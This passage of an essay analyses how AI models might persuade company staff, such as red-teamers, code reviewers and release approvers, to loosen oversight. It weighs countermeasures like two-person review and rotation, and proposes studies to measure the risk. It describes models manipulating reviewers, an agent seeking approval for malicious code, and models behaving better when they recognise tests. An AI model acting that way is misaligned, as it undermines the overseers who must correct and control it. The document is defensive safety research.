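Later measures were gentler. In August 2025, OpenAI began reminding ChatGPT users to take a break during long sessions, but its announcement included no evidence that the reminders changed what anyone believed. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they should take a break and are not talking to a human. Such reminders rest on the assumption that people have lost track of time and would stop if reminded. Allan Brooks had doubts about his chatbot but kept going, so he might well have dismissed a reminder.

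The logs that Moore's team collected give some idea of what firm caps might achieve. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, or about seven turns, so a six-turn cap would hardly have shortened them, and some users pasted the chatbot's personality into new conversations anyway. The daily cap of 60 turns would have slowed users far more. They exchanged about 20,600 messages each on average, or some 10,300 turns, which would have taken nearly six months under that cap. But they could have got around it by opening a second chatbot.

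Short conversations can even do harm if the model is good. In Nicholls's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 gave safer replies to a delusional user when they had more of the conversation in context. A model that starts afresh every six turns can't detect that a user has been getting steadily worse.

Such tight limits would be impractical for engineers, since a single coding task can involve dozens of exchanges. The objection is stronger for red-teaming, because GPT-4o's replies in the same tests became much riskier as the conversation grew, and a team that held only short conversations would have missed most of the problem. A company could have software play the user in the longest tests and ask people to read the results. But simulated users are less inventive than skilled red-teamers, and the people would still spend hours reading a model's text, even if it did not respond to them. The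 company would keep more of the benefit of human testing if it set a daily limit on each person's open-ended conversation and had somebody else continue the test from a written plan.

### Logging and the privacy of staff

Logs help only if somebody can recognise a problem in them, which is hard with red-teamers because their job is to produce alarming conversations. One remedy is for red-teamers to write down in advance what a session is meant to test, what role they will play and when they will stop. By comparing the conversation with the plan, a reader could distinguish a red-teamer who spends a planned hour pretending to believe that a model is suffering from one who continues for three more evenings after the test has ended. The plan takes a few minutes to write. Red-teamers often find their best results by following something unexpected, so the rule would have to let them revise the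 plan.

The harm to privacy is greater. Employees may ask a model about an illness, a failing marriage or a disagreement with their manager. Some may use it to draft a complaint about the company's safety practices. If they think managers read these conversations, they will probably have them at home with a public chatbot, where the company has no record of them. A manager could also easily discredit a critic by searching months of recorded private remarks for something odd.

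The sensible compromise depends on which model an employee is using. A company has good reason to record every conversation with an unreleased model, because it is a company system and may behave in unknown ways. The company has much less reason to record what employees do with a public product on their own phones. Even for internal models, a small group outside the employee's line of management could control the records, note why it opened each one, and have no say in pay or promotion.

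Some evidence suggests that people behave better when someone watching them can report misconduct. Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*, ran experiments with 2,506 people in nine countries. Bribery fell substantially when they added a monitor, because participants expected the monitor to expose them. Logging may therefore deter an employee who knowingly gives a model access against the rules. If the employee sincerely thinks the model has earned the access, logging helps only if someone reading the logs notices.

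### A second person and correlated failure

Requiring two people to approve a decision guards against a model that persuades only one of them. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of wrongly persuading any given reviewer to approve an important request. If the reviewers' errors are independent, the chance that it persuades both is 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000. But if it persuades the second reviewer in 30% of the cases in which it persuades the first, the chance is 30% of 1%, or 3 in 1,000. That is still lower than the risk with one reviewer, but 30 times higher than if their errors were independent.

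Two reviewers' errors can be this closely linked even if the reviewers never speak to each other. If 29 out of 30 requests from a model contain arguments that fool nobody, and the other contains a convincing argument that fools each reviewer 30% of the time, then each reviewer is fooled by 1% of requests overall. But if the first reviewer has been fooled, the request must be the one with the convincing argument, so the second reviewer has a 30% chance of being fooled too.

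Reviewers who consult the same model are especially likely to miss the same problems. If the model tends to miss a certain security flaw, it may leave the flaw in code it writes, and both reviewers may then read in its output that the code is safe. The same could happen with a separate copy of the model, which is a reason not to count Anthropic's automated Claude reviewer as a fully independent check on code that Claude wrote. Colleagues may also share an office, a deadline and a high opinion of their company's product, and adding a second reviewer doesn't remove those influences.

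A company can weaken these links by giving the second reviewer the code, the test results and the request, but not the model's argument or the first reviewer's verdict. The second reviewer could also run their own tests, and use a model from another company or no model at all. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) recommend exploring checks by models from different vendors. This should help, although models trained on much of the same text may share some errors.

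People may also take less care when they know someone else will check. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their errors are independent, together they miss 1%. But if each relaxes because of the other and misses 35%, together they miss about 12%, which is worse than one careful reviewer alone. Both of the Indian loan officers apparently neglected loans for which nobody could assign the blame. Asking each reviewer to record a verdict, with reasons, before seeing the other's would at least show who had missed what.

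Requiring a second person helps most clearly when one person would otherwise control every step. The New Zealand school employee created and approved 77 false invoices and paid the money to himself. A second person who looked at the invoices might have noticed that nobody had done the work. But people also override existing controls, which was the main weakness in 19% of the cases in ACFE's study. At an AI company, this is most likely to happen the evening before a release, when the second reviewer is asleep and a senior manager wants an answer.

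Requiring a second approval also takes time and blocks some good decisions. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of sound requests, and they err independently, requiring both to agree blocks nearly 10% of those requests. A company that merges thousands of machine-written changes could not have two people review every one, but it could do so for the few decisions that are hard to reverse, such as releasing a model, widening its access to internal systems or switching off a safeguard.

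### Supervision, confidential help and stepping back

Personnel security means protecting an organisation from people it trusts. Paul Martin, who once headed the British government's authority on the subject, wrote a paper with Sarah Mercer, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. The paper mostly treats AI systems as potential insiders, but it also mentions that an AI system might persuade a systems manager to widen its access by claiming it needs more to do its job.

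Martin and Mercer give three principles for security against human insiders. Preventing harm is better than catching the culprit afterwards, the risk changes as people adapt to the defences, and no single measure is enough because the risk arises from the whole organisation. They add that most known insiders began to do harm only after they joined. At an AI company, screening job applicants can therefore do little about a belief that an employee forms two years later, in conversation with a model that did not exist when they were hired.

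They also warn about employees who keep their old access when they change jobs. Rotation would make this worse unless the company removed each reviewer's permissions when their turn ended. Otherwise, after a year of monthly rotation, 12 people could approve a model's requests, and a persuasive model would need to convince only the most willing of them.

Supervision is the most ordinary of the measures they list. A manager who talks regularly with a red-teamer may notice lost sleep, withdrawal from colleagues or a sudden refusal to run a routine test. In ACFE's figures, organisations with management review had a median loss of $84,000, compared with $186,000 for those without it, though the same caution about better-run organisations applies. Supervision will fail if the manager uses the same model all day and shares the red-teamer's enthusiasm for it, or if the manager is too busy to ask.

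Some employees will notice a change in themselves before anyone else does. Martin and Mercer list reporting channels, investigations and sanctions, but don't discuss confidential help or a way to give up access without punishment. Both seem important in cases of persuasion, because an employee who expects an investigation has good reason to keep quiet.

Confidential help could come from a counsellor, or from a colleague who has never used the model and doesn't report to the employee's manager. The company would have to clear this person to hear about unreleased systems, because secrecy otherwise prevents staff from telling anyone outside what is troubling them. ACFE found that the median fraud loss was 36% lower at organisations with employee support programmes, but these organisations didn't detect fraud any sooner. This is consistent with support helping people before their problems grow,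 though richer employers may also be more likely to offer it. Financial trouble is a common motive for fraud, and nobody has shown that the same kind of support would help someone who is starting to trust a model too much.

Employees should also be able to stop working with a model for a while, without giving a reason and without losing pay or standing. The company could offer the same arrangement when a colleague or a log reader raises a concern. The employee would give up access to the model and the power to approve its requests, but colleagues would still judge any report the employee had already made on its merits. Otherwise, managers could use the procedure to get rid of critics. Any removal the employee hasn't asked for should require a second person's confirmation and end on a fixed date unless new evidence appears.

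The arrangement should restrict only an employee's access to a model. Google could have taken Lemoine off LaMDA when he first brought his findings to a vice president, while letting him keep his job and his opinion. It would still have been entitled to discipline him for disclosing confidential material. If the company makes clear that it punishes people for such breaches but not for their beliefs, the next engineer with a strange idea has a reason to mention it early. Even so, some employees will stay silent, because losing access to the newest model means losing the most interesting part of the job.

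### Choosing measures before the risk is clear

Nobody knows whether persuasion builds up slowly or happens quickly in a few susceptible people. A company should therefore prefer measures that help in both cases and have few downsides if the danger turns out to be small.

Requiring a second person to approve decisions that are hard to reverse passes this test best. Suppose a company makes 100 such decisions a year, each with the 1% risk used above. With one reviewer, it should expect one bad approval a year. With two, even if their errors overlap as heavily as in the 30% example, it should expect one about every three years. If each extra review takes two hours, that adds 200 hours of work a year, which is trivial for a company with thousands of employees. The 1% is invented, but the extra review takes so little time that a much smaller risk could justify it when a mistake would be serious.

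Requiring a second person also removes most of the danger in rotation. Suppose the ten reviewers, each with a 5% chance of being susceptible, work in five pairs who must agree. If susceptibility is independent, the chance that any pair contains two susceptible people is about 1.2%, compared with a 40% chance that at least one of the ten is susceptible. If a susceptible reviewer's partner is also susceptible 30% of the time, the chance of such a pair rises to about 7%, slightly worse than the 5% risk from a single reviewer. Independence matters more than the number of reviewers, so the company should give reviewers separate evidence and fresh conversations before it adds more people.

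Confidential help and a way to step back without blame are also worth adopting now. They are cheap, and they would help exhausted or lonely employees even if no model had persuaded anyone. Their benefit is unproven, and Martin and Mercer describe the evidence on insider risk in general as "flimsy".

The case for rotation is weaker, and companies should use it selectively. It makes most sense for red-teamers who hold long, open-ended conversations, because their work most resembles the cases and the risk may well grow with time. Code reviewers need it less, because their main weakness is relying too much on the model, and a newcomer who knows the code poorly may rely on it even more. Strictly capping everyone's conversations or searching employees' private chats would burden staff heavily, and no one has measured the benefit.

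Rotating reviewers is harder for small companies. In ACFE's data, 8% of organisations with fewer than 100 employees used job rotation or mandatory leave, compared with 32% of larger ones. A company with four people who understand its model well can't keep replacing them, but it can have two of them examine a release separately.

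## Measuring staff persuasion in safety evaluations and risk reports

An AI company can require two people to approve a release without knowing how likely a model is to wrongly persuade either of them. But it needs at least a rough estimate of that likelihood to judge which precautions are worthwhile. Safety evaluations rarely provide one, because they mostly test the model and the software around it. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026), a paper from FAR.AI, points out that research on supervising untrustworthy models tends to assume that human oversight is scarce but reliable.

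That assumption can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose an agent attempts something harmful in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, and the company assumes that reviewers stop 95% of these attempts. One task in 200,000 then ends in harm. But the company may have measured that 95% by showing reviewers harmful code without any explanation. If the agent's explanations make reviewers miss 20% of the attempts instead of 5%, one task in 50,000 ends in harm. The company has then underestimated the risk by a factor of four, even though it correctly measured how often the agent attempts harm.

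### Frequency, probability and harm

A common way to estimate such a risk, which Levy's team also use, is to multiply three numbers:

Risk = number of consequential decisions × chance that persuasion turns a decision the wrong way × harm from a wrong decision

Reviewers make mistakes without persuasion, so the chance in this formula is only the difference that persuasion makes. Suppose reviewers wrongly approve 4% of flawed code changes on their own and 6% after the model argues for the changes. Persuasion has added two percentage points, so if 1 change in 200 is flawed, it causes 1 wrong approval per 10,000 changes reviewed. The difference can also be negative, because a poor argument may make a reviewer suspicious of a flawed change they would otherwise have approved.

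The table uses invented figures to show how the formula works for three kinds of decision.

| Decision | Times a year | Chance that persuasion turns it wrong | Wrong decisions a year | Harm from each | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a code change | 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Widening an agent's access | 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 | $5 million | $1 million |
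| Releasing a model | 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.005 | $1 billion | $5 million |

Code changes produce by far the most wrong decisions but the least expected harm. Releases have the highest expected harm only because of the billion-dollar estimate, which is the least certain figure in the table. If that estimate were ten times too high, widening an agent's access would have a higher expected harm than releases.

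A company can count its decisions from its own records. The count will probably grow as agents do more of the work, and if it grows tenfold, so does the expected harm, even if staff are no easier to persuade. The company can only guess at the harm from a bad release. The chance of persuasion is also largely guesswork at present, but it is the estimate that an experiment could improve most. Eight experts surveyed by FAR.AI estimated on average that persuasion would raise the chance of a harmful decision by 20 to 30 percentage points, but they disagreed widely.

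### Google's threshold and its human studies

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes manipulation among the capabilities that could cause severe harm at certain levels unless the company adds safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably follow. Google calls the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, was the latest that Google DeepMind listed in July.

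This threshold is mainly about the public. Google classes manipulation as misuse, in which somebody uses a model to harm others. When a model reaches the threshold, Google requires safeguards against misuse before it releases the model outside the company, but not before its own employees use it. This approach suits the danger of a fraudster who needs access to the product, but does little for an employee whom the model misleads without being asked to. The framework considers insiders as people who might misuse a model, and it treats background checks and access restrictions as sufficient for now.

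A separate threshold covers use by staff. A model reaches it if it understands its situation and can get around basic oversight so well that Google cannot rule out that it will seriously undermine human control. Google periodically assesses the risk from such models, including high-risk uses inside the company, and adds safeguards if it finds the risk unacceptable. A model that talks a reviewer into approving something might count as getting around oversight, but Google does not mention persuasion in the definition.

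Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) keeps the same division, placing manipulation under misuse and covering loss of control in a separate chapter. According to the company's summary, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the thresholds for cyberattacks, for help with biological weapons and for getting around oversight. The summary does not list manipulation. The finding about oversight gives Google reason to look closely at how Argon behaves with the company's staff, but its manipulation tests were designed to assess misuse.

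*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes how Google developed its method for those tests in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers recruited participants through crowd-working platforms and asked them to rate their view of a public policy, an investment or a food supplement from 0 to 100. Some participants then read one-sided information cards. The others talked for at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to push them in one direction. In roughly half of these conversations, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and in the rest they told it not to deceive anyone. Afterwards participants could act on their view, for example by agreeing to sign a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

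In the conversations about public policy, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when told to and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden aim. Both versions changed more opinions than the cards did, but there was no significant difference between them. A company that only counted manipulative tactics in its chat logs would have expected the version told to use them to be much more effective, so it also has to measure what people decide.

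The results also varied widely between topics and countries. The model did worst on health, where the version with only a hidden aim was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference people already had. Participants in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on nearly every measure. In Google's summary of the work, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) emphasises that success in one area did not predict success in another, and that laboratory results may not predict behaviour elsewhere. A model that is bad at selling supplements could therefore still be good at persuading staff to approve code.

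### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

OpenAI used to rate how persuasive its models were, but in April 2025 it dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which now tracks three other areas of capability. Its recent models had reached the "medium" level of persuasion risk by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and would also limit the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying and investigate misuse. These limits and investigations protect the public, but they don't cover an employee who asks an unreleased model whether a safeguard is still necessary.

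The framework may change again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was on the way, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still linked to the 2025 version. OpenAI still covers persuasion in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A model that manipulated an employee into loosening control over it would fall under both harmful manipulation and loss of control, so the people assessing each risk could leave the case to those assessing the other.

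In November 2026 OpenAI described how it tests models for misaligned behaviour and monitors them closely while employees use them. This monitoring might catch a model trying to mislead an employee, but it would not show whether the employee believed the model.

Anthropic's risk reports deal more directly with use inside the company, because their subject is sabotage by the model itself. In the first, a 2025 pilot, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. The non-profit evaluator METR examined that argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Levy and colleagues mention that in a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic names social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) as something that could contribute to several of the main risks.

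Anthropic has also run simulations to test whether models from six developers, including its own, would pursue their own motives against a user's instructions, for example by steering a human coworker. These simulations measure how inclined a model is to act this way towards staff, but because the coworkers are simulated, they can't show how often real ones would go along with it.

### METR, AISI and the European Union

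According to Levy and colleagues, METR's 2026 *Frontier Risk Report* mentions that persuasion could weaken human control in a diffuse way but does not examine the possibility. This omission matters for company staff because many small, reasonable-looking approvals are harder to notice than one large mistake.

AISI has done more to measure propensity. After the July 2026 incident, in which an agent tried to get malicious code approved, AISI built a test for similar behaviour with a simulated internet connection. Levy and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra showed a similar propensity to deceive users. The people at risk in July were outsiders working on an open-source project, but their decision about whether to approve the code was much like those that an AI company's code reviewers make every day.

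European rules on manipulation focus on the result. The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The European Commission's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcome, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. An employee could be the victim under such a definition, but the harm from a bad approval might come months later and to somebody else. Google's researchers count the attempt as a harm in itself, partly because a company can observe a model's behavior before release but not all of its consequences.

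*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) proposed that a company's safety case should explicitly cover the manipulation of employees. A safety case is a structured argument that the risk of using a model is acceptable. An argument that covers manipulation would be much stronger if it included an experiment on people who do those employees' jobs.

### What a study of staff would need

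The decisions in the experiment need known correct answers. Google's studies could show that participants changed their opinions of public policies, but not whether they ended up closer to the truth, because nobody can mark such opinions as correct. With code, researchers can plant faults in some changes and leave the others sound. They should count both the faulty changes that reviewers approve and the sound ones they reject, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

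The work also has to resemble the real job. If one change in ten contains a fault, reviewers will find one every few days and stay alert, whereas a reviewer who has seen no fault for months may have stopped looking. But a study with as few faults as the real job would take years. A compromise is to plant somewhat more faults than usual and treat the share that staff miss as a low estimate of what they would miss in real work.

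A study could separate persuasion from over-reliance by comparing three groups of staff. The first reviews changes without an assistant. The second works with an honest assistant, which gives the evidence on both sides and admits when it is unsure. The third works with the same model, instructed to get the changes approved. If the groups wrongly approve 8%, 10% and 15% of the faulty changes, having an assistant adds two percentage points and the attempt to persuade adds another five. Google's studies compared a persuasive model with one-sided cards, so part of any difference may come from having a conversation. An honest assistant might also lower the error rate by spotting faults, and a company would want to know how much of that benefit is lost when the assistant tries to persuade.

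Participants should resemble the staff in question. Crowd workers who chat about supplements for a small bonus lack an engineer's knowledge, but they also aren't working to a deadline or used to the model being right. A company could recruit its own employees for tests involving code review, and perhaps former red-teamers for tests involving open-ended conversations.

The number of people needed is large but manageable. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 10% and 15%, researchers need about 680 faulty changes in each of the two groups. Someone who misses one fault is more likely to miss the next, so each participant's judgements will be correlated. If each participant reviews 14 faulty changes, even a modest correlation of 0.1 means the study needs about 112 people per group, compared with 49 if the judgements were independent. Studying much rarer errors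 this way is impractical, since detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would take more than 23,000 faulty changes in each group.

The study should last for weeks, since a short chat can't show how a month of good service from a chatbot affects a reviewer's caution. Participants could take the same kind of test before they start and every two weeks after that. The pattern of errors would show whether risk grows with exposure or comes mostly from a few susceptible people, which determines how much rotating reviewers would help.

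Getting consent is awkward because warning participants changes how easily they are persuaded. They could agree beforehand that some of their decisions over the next two months will be tests and that the assistant may argue for wrong answers, without being told which decisions are tests. They would probably be more careful than usual, at least in the first week, which is another reason to run the study for longer. The researchers must also make sure that no planted fault can reach real systems.

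Employees may find it hard to refuse a request from their employer, so an outside body should recruit them, and their managers should never learn who took part or how they did. An internal ethics board chaired by independent academics approved Google's studies. At the end, participants watched a video and read an explanation of what had been invented, then had to pass a short quiz on it. Staff would need a more personal debriefing that covers each decision they got wrong and what the assistant wrote about it, because they will go back to using the model, or its successor, the next morning. If the study leaves them with misplaced trust in the model, or with a distrust so general that they ignore its correct warnings, they will be worse at their jobs.

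### Obstacles to measuring persuasion

Even a well-run study would measure only what happens when researchers tell a model to persuade. The chance in the formula also depends on how often a model would try without such instructions, which is harder to test because a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. thezvi notes that Gemini 4 Argon is much more likely than earlier Gemini models to recognise that it is being evaluated, and that the evidence on how much this distorts the results is mixed.

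Testing simulated staff would be quicker and cheaper than testing real ones, and nobody would have to consent. But Google's researchers found that their model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated people than with real ones. They think the simulated people probably behaved differently in conversation. If simulation changes even how the model behaves, it is a doubtful guide to how real staff would respond.

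Decisions about whether to release a model matter most and are the hardest to study. A company can study thousands of code changes, but it releases only a few models a year, and perhaps a dozen people take part in each decision. An experiment on a dozen people could not detect a five-point difference. Google found that results did not carry over from finance to health, so a company should hesitate to apply results from code review to release decisions. It could ask other managers to decide on past releases in which a problem later came to light, but managers who follow the industry might remember what happened.

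Many staff may also have moved on to a newer model before the researchers finish, since a six-week study takes several months once recruitment and analysis are included. The company would still learn something about the reviewers, such as how much their caution fades, but it would have to repeat at least a small part of the study with each important model.

A company also has reasons not to publish its results. A bad result could delay a product or alarm customers, and a detailed account of which arguments worked on its reviewers might help somebody mislead them. Publishing the error rates and the test design, while showing the conversations only to outside assessors under confidentiality, would address most of the second concern without giving the company an excuse to hide bad results.

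### What routine surveys could detect

Surveys of staff attitudes are far cheaper than experiments, and a company can repeat them every few months. They detect broad changes well but can miss a model that influences only a few people. If 5,000 employees rate their trust in a model's work from 0 to 10, and the model raises the ratings of 20 of them by five points each, the average rises by only 0.02, even if those 20 include everyone who approves a release.

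A rise in trust may also be justified, since models do improve. To separate the effects of a new model from those of other events that month, a company could give the model to a randomly chosen half of its teams two weeks early. It would survey both halves before anyone had the model, and again just before the second half received it. If trust rose more in the teams that got the model first, early access would be the likely cause, although excitement about a new tool could account for some of the difference.

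To find out whether the extra trust is deserved, the company needs to compare it with how many planted faults staff catch when they review the model's work. There is little reason to worry if they catch as many as before, but if they catch fewer, they have become careless, however satisfied they say they are in the survey.

Few people would answer yes if a staff survey asked whether a model had manipulated them, so it is better to ask about behavior, such as how many changes they approved last week without reading them. Staff will answer more honestly if the survey is anonymous, but the company then can't identify anyone who needs help.

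Until these measurements exist, a risk report can at least show how much its conclusion depends on human review. The company would state what share of harmful attempts it assumes reviewers will miss, then repeat the calculation with five times that share. For the agent that attempts harm in 1 of 10,000 tasks, raising the share from 5% to 25% raises the rate of harm from 1 in 200,000 tasks to 1 in 40,000. If the company would still use the model at the higher rate, it need not wait for a study of its staff. Otherwise, its case for using the model depends on reviewers it has not tested.
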